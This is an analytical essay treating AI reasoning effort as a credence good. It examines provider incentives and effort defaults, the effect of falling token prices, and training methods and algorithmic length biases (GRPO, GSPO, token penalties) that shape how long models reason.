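Economists call a service a credence good if buyers cannot tell how much of it they needed, even after receiving it. In car repair, a standard example, the owner knows the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reasoning effort. If a user gets a right answer, a tenth of the thinking might have produced it too, but running the task again to find out is rarely worth the money. If the answer is wrong, the user doesn't know whether more thinking would have helped. Users often cannot read the reasoning they paid for. Sun and colleagues argue that providers should make these charges verifiable.

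This weakens the main restraint on a provider that charges per token. The calculation above assumed that customers notice when their payoff falls, but the previous section showed that they need thousands of attempts to detect moderate overthinking from results alone. If a 1% fall in payoff drove away only 2% of the work, the provider's profit would peak at about 30,000 tokens. Customers could spot that much waste far more easily on their bills, so they would probably become more sensitive to it. Under a flat subscription, the hidden harm is too little thinking, because a user may blame a failure on the task's difficulty.

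An incentive to pad a model's reasoning is not evidence that any provider does so. A company with many similar tasks and an automatic way to check the answers can also avoid paying for unneeded reasoning by comparing results at several effort settings. Alfred and Bob (2026, *Low-effort-first reasoning*) ran this comparison for Workloft, a firm that had been paying for high effort by default. Low effort passed as many of the 17 test tasks as high effort did and cost 43% less. Seventeen tasks are too few to rule out a real difference in quality. Someone with a single unusual question cannot run such a test.

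### How providers have set effort

The best-documented case is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 23 April 2026) explains that the company chooses each effort level as a point on the curve relating thinking to performance, then sets one level as the default in Claude Code. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with the default effort level set to high. Users complained that the model used a disproportionate number of tokens and sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen.

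On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium. In its internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, and it made usage limits last longer. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to show people how to change the setting, but most kept the default. On 7 April Anthropic reversed the decision, which it now calls the wrong trade-off. Users had said they would rather start with higher intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

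The dispute is what one would expect under a flat subscription, where the provider saves money when the model thinks less, while subscribers want it to think more. But Anthropic's stated reasons were delay and usage limits, which matter to users too, and in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) the company denied that a shortage of computing power caused the change. Settings stayed the same in the API, which developers pay per token to use in their own programs. That also fits the incentives, but the API doesn't use the product default that Anthropic changed, so the difference is weak evidence of motive.

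The case is clearer evidence about who controls computation. Most users kept the default, so Anthropic's choice of default determined how much thinking they got. Fortune (2026) reported in April that people paying for the Pro versions of Cowork, another Anthropic agent, or of the Claude desktop program could not change it.

Even a provider, which has full access to the model and its reasoning that customers lack, can find it hard to tell which tokens are useful. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude Code to 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, 100 words in a final response. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and removed the instruction on 20 April.

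When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it automated part of the choice with a router in ChatGPT that decided whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should handle each request. OpenAI said it trained the router on signals including when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. These signals show when an answer disappointed someone, but a subscriber who gets a good answer has little reason to complain that it took too many tokens. OpenAI decides how heavily to weigh the cost of those tokens.

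Providers can also change how much a model reasons. micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (November 2026) compared models' reasoning tokens with those of their opponents on the same tasks, using data from Agent Duel, a service micjm built in which coding agents compete on real work. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had used about as many reasoning tokens as their opponents, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol used far fewer. Drops this large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.0064 for Astra and 0.00013 for Sol).

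The post concludes that OpenAI tuned the new models for cost and that they now underthink. The first conclusion is plausible, but token counts alone can't establish the second, since a model that reasons more efficiently also uses fewer tokens. The counts also come from a single service with its own mix of users and tasks. If token use also fell elsewhere, profit per token cannot be OpenAI's only incentive, because the change would reduce the number of tokens it sells. Competition over the cost of a finished task could explain the fall, as could flat-rate subscriptions or a shortage of chips.

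There are other signs that buyers' complaints about cost affect providers. *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic released that model in July with a choice of low, medium or high effort, when business customers were increasingly worried about their bills. Anthropic's advice on spending less, *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026), warns that setting effort too high makes Claude deliberate for longer than the task warrants, which costs more and can make the answer worse. It also warns that Claude stops early if effort is too low, perhaps answering from the first search result instead of the third, and that the answer still looks finished.

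No single default can suit everyone, because users place different values on success. Martin reports that moving Claude Fable 5 from low to maximum effort on a set of very hard programming tasks raised its score from 11.5% to 30.9% and its cost from $5.35 to $19.00 per task, or about $70 for each additional task solved. That is worth paying for a company that would lose thousands of dollars from an unsolved bug, but probably not for a hobbyist. The user knows the stakes, the provider knows how success usually rises with spending, and only the model examines the particular task before the thinking starts. Good decisions require all of this information, but an effort setting conveys very little of it. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) even advises users to set effort by their general type of work and not to adjust it for each task.

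### What falling prices change

On the success curve in the worked example, cutting the price from $10 to $1 per million tokens raises an optimal agent's use from about 7,600 tokens to about 12,200. The bill still falls, from about 7.6 cents to 1.2 cents, because the price drops by 90% while token use rises by only about 60%. The extra tokens raise the chance of success by less than two percentage points.

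Cheaper tokens also reduce the cost of thinking for too long or too briefly. At the new price, using twice the optimal number of tokens loses about 1 cent per task instead of 6, and using half the optimal number loses about 3 cents instead of 8. On a task of fixed value and difficulty, falling prices thus weaken the pressure to think for the right length of time, especially the pressure against overthinking.

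Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching various scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do as well for 0.04 cents per question. The cost of a given level of performance falls by 66% per quarter at first, but by only 32% per quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance before competition lowers the price.

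Estimates of how fast costs fall vary with the test and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct solution fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only about threefold on another. Prices can also change substantially within a few weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the effective price of OpenAI's tokens had fallen 38% since the start of August, and the price of Anthropic's had fallen 22%.

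The cost of reaching a given benchmark score depends on the price per token and the number of tokens needed. Cheaper tokens raise the optimal amount of thinking, but a better model, which needs fewer tokens, may lower it. If progress on the worked task were twice as fast, with 1,000 in place of 2,000 in the curve, the best stopping point at $10 per million tokens would fall from 7,600 tokens to about 4,500. So we can't infer from a 13-fold fall in the cost of a given score whether an optimal agent would now think for longer or for less time.

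A lower token price doesn't imply smaller total bills either. The first token of thinking becomes worthwhile on tasks worth as little as 0.22 cents, a tenth of the previous threshold, and much harder tasks become worth attempting. Buyers also move to more capable models instead of buying last year's performance at this year's price. According to the Straits Times article, daily token use in the United States grew 100-fold in two years. A company with a hundred times as many tasks can lose more in total from small errors on each, so pressure to cut costs may continue as prices fall. But it will then come mainly from the largest and most repetitive uses, where a company can measure the waste and afford to remove it.

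### The model and the product around it

A product can avoid wasting computation even if its model can't judge how much thinking a task needs. Suppose a model always uses 2,500 tokens at low effort and 12,500 at high effort. Half its tasks are easy, with a success-curve parameter of 500, and half are hard, with a parameter of 4,000. At $10 per million tokens, the best amount of thinking is about 2,600 tokens for the easy tasks and 12,500 for the hard ones. If a router sorts the tasks correctly and sets the effort level for each, the product will use close to the best number of tokens on every task.

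If the router fails and sends everything to high effort, each easy task loses about 9 cents of net value. If it sends everything to low effort, each hard task loses about 34 cents. The product performed well only because of the router. Without it, the model would not adjust its computation to the task. Real models are less rigid, but Sun and colleagues found that higher effort acted more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like a budget adjusted to each task's difficulty.

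Conversely, a harness can make a sensible model waste tokens. On 26 March Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old reasoning from any session left idle for more than an hour, which should have made the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude lost track of why it had made earlier choices and became repetitive. The deletions also forced the system to reprocess text it could otherwise have read from a cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits sooner than expected. An outside observer might easily have blamed the model's judgement for the repetition and excess token use.

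Written instructions can have similar effects. In a customer-support test that Martin describes, telling Claude Opus 5 to "verify twice" made it look up every refund order a second time. A request for maximum thoroughness produced dozens of unnecessary searches. The model was following the prompt, so the waste came from whoever wrote it.

Bounded optimality is a standard for the whole program, which includes both the model and its harness, so a good router brings the program closer to meeting it. The distinction between model and product still matters for prediction. A product's bills and success rates are evidence about the whole program on its usual tasks, but only weak evidence about how long the same model would think in another company's harness or on a task that the router's designers did not foresee.

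The distinction also matters when a company wants a cheaper product, because it will usually start with the easiest saving, which may not change the model's thinking. In one of Martin's tests, a simulated retail help desk, storing the repeated part of the prompt cut costs by about 73% without retraining the model or changing the success rate. On a set of legal questions, combining low effort, stored prompts and a discount for work that could wait cut costs by about 67%, again without retraining, and changed accuracy by less than a point.

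## Training methods that charge models for thinking

A company that wants its model to think for the right length of time can include a penalty for computation in the training reward. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, but most of the resulting rewards differ from the value of success minus the cost of tokens. A model that perfectly optimised such a reward would still think too much on some tasks and too little on others.

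### The simplest price

The most direct method gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts λ points for every token. This is the simplest length penalty, a term in the training reward that subtracts points for longer output. If a model thinks for t tokens and succeeds with probability p(t), its average reward is

p(t) − λ × t.

If a model's reward is 1 for success minus λ for each token, its expected reward peaks where one more token raises the chance of success by λ, so a model that fully optimised the reward would stop there. That is the right place to stop for a user who values success at V dollars and pays P dollars per token if λ = P/V.

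Using one λ for every task treats all successes as equally valuable. With λ = 0.00001, the model in the worked example would use 7,600 tokens, which is optimal when success is worth $1 and tokens cost $10 per million. On an otherwise identical task worth $10, it would still use 7,600 tokens instead of 12,200, and the user would lose about 13 cents of a possible $8.86. On a task worth 2 cents, it would spend 7.6 cents on tokens to gain 1.8 cents. A developer could correct this by scaling the reward for success to each task's value and stating that value in the prompt, but none of the methods below does so.

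Even a correctly set penalty on thinking can make learning harder. Early in training, a model may solve hard problems so rarely that the penalty for long attempts outweighs the reward they bring on average, so training favours giving up. Giving up would be sensible if the model could never improve, but it removes attempts the model might have learned from. Partly for this reason, researchers often use a gentler or more complicated penalty.

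### Rational Metareasoning

De Sabbata and colleagues, whose formula for the value of computation appears earlier, also turned it into a training reward. For a question x with a known right answer y, De Sabbata and colleagues score a chain of reasoning z as

R(z) = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z).

Here π(y | x) is the model's probability of giving the right answer immediately, and π(y | z, x) is its probability after the reasoning z. The charge per token, γ, was 0.1. This value was chosen to put the charge for reasoning on a similar scale to the benefit, not to match any market price.

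They trained the model by expert iteration, in which a model learns to imitate the best of its own attempts:

1. The model writes four chains of reasoning for each question.
2. A program calculates each chain's reward and subtracts the average for that question.
3. The program discards chains with below-average rewards, and can also discard those that lead to wrong answers.
4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining chains, then use it to write the next batch.

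Training ran for five rounds, and the number of questions grew from 1,024 to 4,096. The questions covered school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. The main comparison was with STaR, an earlier method that uses a similar loop but selects reasoning chains by whether they reach the right answer, regardless of length.

| Model | Method | Accuracy (rescaled) | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
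| Llama-3.2-3B | Prompting with examples | 34.8% | 262 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rational Metareasoning | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompting with examples | 56.4% | 254 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rational Metareasoning | 63.5% | 146 |

The method therefore used 23% to 32% fewer tokens than STaR with no loss of accuracy. To find out where the reduction came from, De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if the original model could answer it without reasoning. The smaller model used 50% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% fewer under STaR. The larger model used 36% fewer on easy questions under both methods, so the penalty shortened its reasoning on both kinds of question without making it more selective. Both models still used 70 to 90 tokens on easy questions, although reasoning helped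 little there.

Because this reward uses logarithms, its optimum differs from that of value minus cost. Raising the chance of a right answer from 1% to 2% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 100%, although the second change is worth 50 times as much. On the curve from the worked example, with a charge of 0.00001 per token, the logarithmic reward peaks at about 7,900 tokens, close to the correct 7,600. If the chance of success levels off at 0.9% instead of 90%, the logarithmic reward still peaks at 7,900 tokens, because dividing every probability by 100 leaves their ratios unchanged, but the correct number of tokens falls to zero. The reward also increases when the model becomes more confident in an answer it would have chosen anyway, which has no value under the original formula.

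Training also fell far short of optimising the reward, if the penalty applies to raw token counts, as the formula indicates. On a question with four options, reasoning that raises the probability of the right answer from 25% to 100% earns log 4, or about 1.4, which offsets the penalty for only 14 tokens. The trained models used about ten times as many on average. The filter can only select from chains that the model already writes, and five rounds moved the model only part of the way to the optimum. The experiment shows that a token penalty can remove a good deal of waste, but it provides little evidence of how close to the optimum a model would get if training continued.

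### Charging only for correct answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, applied a length penalty to models that already reasoned at length. One of them filled more than a page when asked for 1 + 1. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct answer earns

1 − α × σ((length − average length) / standard deviation of length),

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The average and standard deviation come from the model's correct answers to the same question. Since α is below 1, a correct answer always beats a wrong one, however long it is.

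With α at 0.1, a model with 7 billion parameters went from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and its accuracy fell by one percentage point. With α at 0.2, its token use on the much harder AIME competition fell from about 14,000 to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by two points. Compared with the same training without a penalty, an α of 0.2 reduced token use by 77% on grade-school problems and 22% on AIME. Besides setting the penalty on tokens, α affects how quickly responses shorten during training. When Arora and Zanette raised it to 0.4, responses shortened so quickly that performance suffered, probably because the model had no time to adapt.

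The penalty per token also differs from question to question. Near the average length, one more token lowers the reward by α divided by four times the standard deviation of the lengths. With α at 0.1, that is 0.00025 points if the standard deviation is 100 tokens, but only 0.000005 if it is 5,000. Arora and Zanette chose this scaling to avoid penalizing hard problems too heavily, since those need long reasoning. But a token costs the user the same on any question, so two penalties that differ fifty-fold can't both be right.

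The reward also gives the model no incentive to abandon a hopeless problem, because a wrong answer earns zero whether it takes ten tokens or 30,000. Arora and Zanette prove that their penalty need not reduce accuracy, since under certain assumptions the best policy still answers every question correctly. But they assume that the model can learn any response to any question. Such a model could memorise the answers and would never need to think, so the proof leaves out the trade-off between accuracy and shorter reasoning that makes the problem difficult.

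### How the price can cancel out

Sometimes the size of the penalty makes no difference. Many researchers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each sampled answer against others to the same question. The score is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training encourages answers with higher scores more strongly.

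Suppose every answer in the group is correct, and answer i has length tᵢ. Its reward is 1 − λtᵢ. If the average length is t̄ and the standard deviation of the lengths is s, then the average reward is 1 − λt̄ and the spread of the rewards is λs. The score is therefore

[(1 − λtᵢ) − (1 − λt̄)] / (λs) = (t̄ − tᵢ) / s.

λ has disappeared. Correct answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens score about +1.22, 0 and −1.22, whether λ represents 10 cents or $1,000 per million tokens. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the spread, so an extremely small λ would still matter.) The table shows these scores for λ = 0.00001, along with what happens when a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens joins the group.

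| Correct answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Divided by spread | Divided by spread, with a wrong answer in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.99 | +0.01 | +1.22 | +0.60 |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | +0.58 |
| 3,000 tokens | 0.97 | −0.01 | −1.22 | +0.55 |

A single wrong answer in a group makes the difference in training signal between the shortest and longest correct answers about 53 times smaller. The effective penalty per token therefore depends mostly on whether the group contains a mistake. On tasks that the model always solves, training pushes towards shorter answers at full strength until mistakes appear, however small the nominal penalty is.

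When Arora and Zanette divided by the spread in rewards, responses shortened rapidly and accuracy fell sharply. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers, the division keeps just the sign of the difference in reward. A correct answer of 1,999 tokens then beats one of 2,001 by as much as a correct answer of 1,000 beats one of 3,000.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) shows that the penalty's strength also cancels when every answer in a group is wrong, if wrong answers are penalized for length too. As the answers' lengths converge, the score per token of difference grows without limit. The paper concludes that the scores themselves grow without limit, which is too strong, because two answers of unequal length always score +1 and −1. Penalizing length only in correct answers solves the problem when the whole group is wrong, but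 not when the whole group is correct.

The simplest remedy is to subtract the average and skip the division. The scores in the example are then +0.01, 0 and −0.01, and doubling λ doubles them. Arora and Zanette use a version of this that subtracts the average of the other answers. The variant Dr. GRPO scores each answer as its reward minus the group average, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). *APR* (2026) derives the same cancellation but instead uses DAPO, a method that excludes groups whose answers are all correct. Excluding these groups removes the false signal, but also any pressure to save tokens on tasks that the model always solves, where it could probably save them most safely.

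Two other complaints about length penalties are less serious. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) objects that wrong answers, which aren't penalized for length, distort the average that correct answers are compared with, making the penalty look larger than it should. But subtracting an average shifts every score in the group equally, so the scores of two correct answers still differ by λ times the difference in their lengths, and the best policy stays the same.

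*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) warns that when 15 of 16 answers are correct, a long correct answer can receive a negative score. With the simple reward and λ = 0.00001, this happens when a correct answer is more than 6,250 tokens longer than average. A penalty based on what tokens cost should discourage such answers, since the model usually succeeds with far fewer tokens. The paper proposes choosing a penalty that never gives a negative score to a correct answer of average length. This may stabilise training, but the penalty then depends on the results within a group rather than on the cost of tokens.

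### Choosing a way of thinking in advance

Some methods have the model choose how much to think before it starts. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each response with NoThink, Short or Long. A correct Long answer earns 1 point at any length. A correct Short answer starts at 1.2 points and a correct NoThink answer at 1.3, and both lose a little with every token. Among correct answers, NoThink earns the most points below about 800 tokens, Short from there to 3,000, and Long beyond that. During training, a NoThink answer that passes 1,024 tokens or a Short answer that passes 3,000 counts as wrong.

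If one word earns slightly more reward, the model will choose it more often, get more training on it and soon abandon the others. To prevent this, Kassenaar and colleagues made the model try all three at first, then adjusted the scores to favour whichever it was using too little. They also left out GRPO's division by the spread. After 90 training steps on MATH, the model chose NoThink for about 20% of problems, Short for 32% and Long for 47%. It shifted steadily from NoThink to Long as problems became harder, although training had not included the difficulty ratings.

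On 500 held-out problems, average length fell by 41%, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. Kassenaar and colleagues also trained models that always used one mode. These would have needed 27% more tokens to match the accuracy of the model that chose a mode for each problem, so choosing worked better than simply thinking less.

The reward implies a price per token that depends on how long the Long answer would be. A correct NoThink answer of 256 tokens earns 1.25 points, so the model should choose it over a certain success in Long mode if its chance of being right exceeds 80%. If the Long answer would take 5,000 tokens, the model gives up as much as 20 percentage points of success to save about 4,700 tokens. If success is worth $1, that trade breaks even at $42 per million tokens. For a Long answer of 15,000 tokens, the implied price is only $14. Within Long mode,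 the reward does not penalize extra tokens, and Long answers did grow during training.

For the last 30 steps of training, Kassenaar and colleagues gave 1 point for every correct answer, whatever the mode, to test whether the division of problems among modes would last without the bonuses. It did, but the best policy under that reward is to choose Long whenever extra thinking might help, because Long has no cap. The finished model's sparing use of computation is therefore left over from earlier training, and 30 steps were too few to undo it.

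An earlier attempt with only two modes, Short and Long, failed on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens, and more thinking did not help on the problems the model got wrong, so neither mode had an advantage on any kind of problem. The model settled on one mode within 50 steps in every configuration. Even when it settled on Short, it wrote about 1,000 tokens, as many as in Long mode, so training had not changed its thinking.

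### Solving or skipping under a cap

A cap on total tokens implicitly penalizes each token a model uses, because a token used on one problem is unavailable for the next, where it might have helped the model succeed. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to divide tokens among problems under such a cap. The model received three mathematics problems at once, of widely varying difficulty, and had to answer them in order within 1,024 tokens.

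In the first stage, the model learned by imitation to predict whether each solution would take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512. It also learned to skip problems that it had failed in every sampled attempt. In the second stage, reinforcement learning gave it one point for each problem on which both the answer and the predicted length were right. Zhao and colleagues used the Dr. GRPO algorithm so that the training algorithm itself would not bias the model toward longer or shorter solutions.

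The table gives the average number of correct answers out of three when the harder problems tended to come first.

| Training | Cap of 1,024 tokens | Cap of 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Imitation stage only | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Both stages | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Two stages without length predictions | 1.19 | 0.68 |

The untrained model used most of its tokens on the early problems, while the trained one saved more for later, partly by skipping problems. In one case, it instead solved both of the first two problems with fewer tokens than it had used after the imitation stage, which left enough for the third.

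The requirement to predict length makes this reward differ from the real objective. A model that predicts 256 to 512 tokens and then finds a correct solution in 200 earns nothing unless it pads the answer. Rewarding correct answers alone (last row of the table) did slightly better under the cap used in training, where the reward matched the test exactly, but much worse when the cap was halved. Predicting length seems to have made the policy less specialised to the training cap, though slightly worse under it.

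Even a reward for correct answers alone would not teach a model to save tokens in general. Tokens left over at the end are worth nothing, so on its last problem the model should keep thinking for as long as that might help. A model trained this way learns to value tokens by how much they would help on the few other problems that share the budget, and that value could be far above or below what a customer pays for them.

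### How developers train effort levels

The methods so far build a single penalty or cap on thinking into a model. Effort settings, which are now standard, let a user choose among several. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, notes that each of the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has five or six settings.

The AI company Thinking Machines has described how it trained Inkling, a large open-weight model it released in July 2026. During reinforcement learning on more than 30 million attempts, it varied both the effort level stated in the system message and the penalty per token in the reward, so the model learned to associate each effort level with a penalty. If training fully optimised this reward, the model would stop when one more token adds just enough expected success to offset the penalty at the requested effort level. This partly solves the problem of unequal stakes,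 since a user can request more effort on a more valuable task.

To choose the best level, the user would have to know which one matches their own ratio of token price to task value. Inkling's scale runs from 0 to just under 1, with a default of 0.9, but Thinking Machines has not attached a price to each level. The company's documentation page, *Thinking effort*, suggests trying several values on one's own task. It warns that a higher setting usually encourages more reasoning but does not guarantee a longer or more accurate answer, and that the model may still reason at a setting of 0.

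The training algorithm also matters. If a developer divided scores by their spread, the low and high effort settings would get the same pressure to be brief on every question the model always answered correctly, and would differ only because of questions it sometimes failed. Thinking Machines has not said how it calculates scores.

As training progressed, Inkling's reasoning also became more concise and dropped grammatical padding, but it remained comprehensible. Thinking Machines says that the reward did not target this style and that pressure for efficiency was enough to produce it. The model reached the same point in its reasoning with fewer tokens, rather than just stopping sooner. Penalizing tokens can thus increase a model's success at a given number of tokens, as the strongest version of the forecast requires.

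Other methods train effort levels with targets instead of token penalties. *SABER* (2025) measures how many tokens the original model uses on each training problem, assigns the problem to a budget tier on that basis, and rewards the model for staying within the budget. If the original model overthinks a type of problem, the budget for those problems will probably be too large. *E1* trains models to use a relative amount of thinking, so users don't need to know how difficult a problem is. At maximum effort, the model adapts its token use to difficulty. Neither method makes the model weigh the value of success against the number of tokens it uses.

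### New tasks, prices and stakes

There is fairly good evidence that these policies carry over to new questions of a similar kind. De Sabbata and colleagues tested their models on MMLU-CF, which was not part of training and has 10,000 multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The models used 28% to 36% fewer tokens than those trained with STaR, though they saved less in subjects such as physics that require several steps. The smaller model was slightly more accurate than the STaR version, but the larger one scored 36.4% against 40.2%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The larger model may have learned to omit tokens that the new questions needed.

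Kassenaar and colleagues' model also adjusted sensibly to easier and harder mathematics. Without further training, it used 76% fewer tokens than the original model on grade-school problems but only 12% fewer on AIME, where it chose Long for nearly every problem. Zhao and colleagues also tested their method on code and general multiple-choice questions, but they trained a new model for each. Those results show that the method works in other fields, but not whether a learned policy would transfer to them without retraining.

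There is less evidence on how models respond to token penalties or limits they did not see in training. Rational Metareasoning and Arora and Zanette's method fix the penalty per token during training, so a developer who wants a different one must train another model. Zhao and colleagues tested token caps that their model had not seen in training, and it remained well ahead of the untrained model at all of them. But when the cap rose from 1,024 tokens to 4,096, the share of problems solved stayed between 37% and 38%. Either this small model had no good use for more tokens, or it kept to the short solutions it had learned, and the experiment doesn't show which. Inkling was trained with many different penalties, but only through its effort setting. Nobody has tested whether it would think longer if a user told it that tokens had become cheaper.

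None of these experiments tests whether a model thinks longer when more is at stake. Zhao and colleagues came closest by recalculating their results with three points for the hardest problems, two for the middle ones and one for the easiest. The ranking of methods hardly changed, but they applied the new weights to answers the model had already written, so it could not respond to them. A proper test would state different values for the problems in the prompt and check whether the model shifted tokens to the more valuable ones.

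Most of this research also concerns questions with short, checkable answers. Besides using computation, an agent that searches the web or runs programs incurs fees for tool calls and takes up the user's time. De Sabbata and colleagues say that training such agents would require adding tool costs to their reward, which they have not tested.

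## How training sets the length of reasoning without regard to its value

A model's reasoning can become much longer or shorter during training even when its reward does not depend on length. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with the GRPO algorithm on problems with checkable answers. Its answers grew steadily longer. Some of this growth may have come from a single division in GRPO, although many researchers took it as a sign that the model was learning to check and correct its own work.

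### How GRPO treats long and short answers

After scoring a group of answers, GRPO adjusts the model to increase

(1/G) × Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) × Σₜ rᵢₜ × Aᵢ.

G is the number of answers in the group, Aᵢ is the score of answer i, and |oᵢ| is its length in tokens. The ratio rᵢₜ is the model's current probability of writing the t-th token of answer i, divided by the probability of that token when the model wrote the answer. The full formula also limits how much these probabilities can change in one update.

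The factor 1/|oᵢ| divides each answer's score evenly among its tokens. If a wrong answer has a score of −1, each token receives −0.001 when the answer is 1,000 tokens long, but −0.0001 when it is 10,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers more weakly than short ones, so wrong answers tend to grow. Correct answers tend to shrink because each token receives a larger positive score when the answer is short.

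This is a length bias, a tendency of a training method to lengthen or shorten output for reasons unrelated to the value of the thinking. It can be large compared with the price of tokens. In effect, GRPO replaces scores of +1 and −1 with +1/L and −1/L, where L is the answer's length in tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the scores for right and wrong answers differ by 0.002, and adding one token to a wrong answer raises its score by 0.000001, or 1/2,000 of that difference. If success is worth $1, this is equivalent to a subsidy of $500 per million tokens for lengthening wrong answers and an equal charge for lengthening correct ones. At 10,000 tokens, the subsidy and the charge are each $50 per million tokens, still five times the price in the worked example.

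The two pressures partly cancel, because a model rarely knows whether its answer will be right. Suppose that a share p of the answers to a question are correct. At some point in one attempt, the chance of success is q, however long the model continues. The average score after division by length is then

(q − p) / (σ × L),

where σ is the spread of the group's rewards. If the attempt is going as well as usual, q equals p and length makes no difference. If it is going better than usual, the average is higher for a quick finish. If it is going worse than usual, the average is higher for a long one. Training thus encourages the model to prolong failing attempts, whether or not more thinking would rescue them.

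### Growth that looked like better reasoning

In March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues described this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They also checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, and found that all five divided by each answer's length, although PPO's formula does not. Such code existed before GRPO. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers pack pretraining text into blocks of equal length, so dividing by length there treats every token alike.

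Their correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant such as the maximum length and drops the division by the spread of rewards. They tested it by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both algorithms as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after improvement had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this later growth and made wrong answers much shorter on the test problems. The correction was compatible with strong performance. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it for 27 hours on eight GPUs scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, then the best result for a model of its kind. Since answers also grew under Dr. GRPO, the bias explains only part of the growth.

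Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argued more strongly that researchers had mistaken a side effect of training for improved reasoning. They trained a model of the same size on the number game Countdown. Under GRPO, its wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. With a simpler method, which trained the model to imitate its own correct answers, lengths stayed roughly constant. When they extended this method to make wrong answers less likely too, the wrong answers lengthened again. Training on wrong answers therefore seems to have caused most of the growth.

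Two of their results fit the argument less well. Correct answers became slightly longer under GRPO, although the division by length should have shortened them. The model that learned only from its correct answers solved 54% of the test problems, compared with 71% for the model trained with GRPO. The extra length may have been partly useful, or learning from mistakes may have helped in some other way.

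### Algorithms and data that shorten answers

In July 2025, four months after the correction to GRPO, researchers introduced Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) to stabilise the training of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. GSPO kept the division by length, but training with it can make answers shorter instead of longer.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*. Both algorithms ignore an example once the model's probability of producing it has changed too much. GRPO applies this limit to single tokens and GSPO to whole answers, so GSPO discards many more tokens. The limits developers commonly use also discard more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate training, and the division by length favours the short ones among them. In GRPO, Liu, Yin and colleagues consider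 correct and wrong answers roughly balanced and the bias "not very significant". The cancellation described above supports this view, but the growth Liu, Chen and colleagues observed suggests the balance is imperfect.

LUSPO corrects the original algorithm by multiplying each answer's contribution by its length, which undoes the division by length. The LUSPO paper compares the two algorithms on a small model and a larger mixture-of-experts model.

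| Model | Algorithm | Average tokens per answer | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% |

For the larger model, about 4,300 extra tokens accompanied a gain of 6.9 percentage points. If the extra tokens caused the gain, then at $10 per million tokens they are worth paying for when a correct answer is worth more than about 62 cents. In that case, GSPO had produced a model whose reasoning was too short for tasks above that value.

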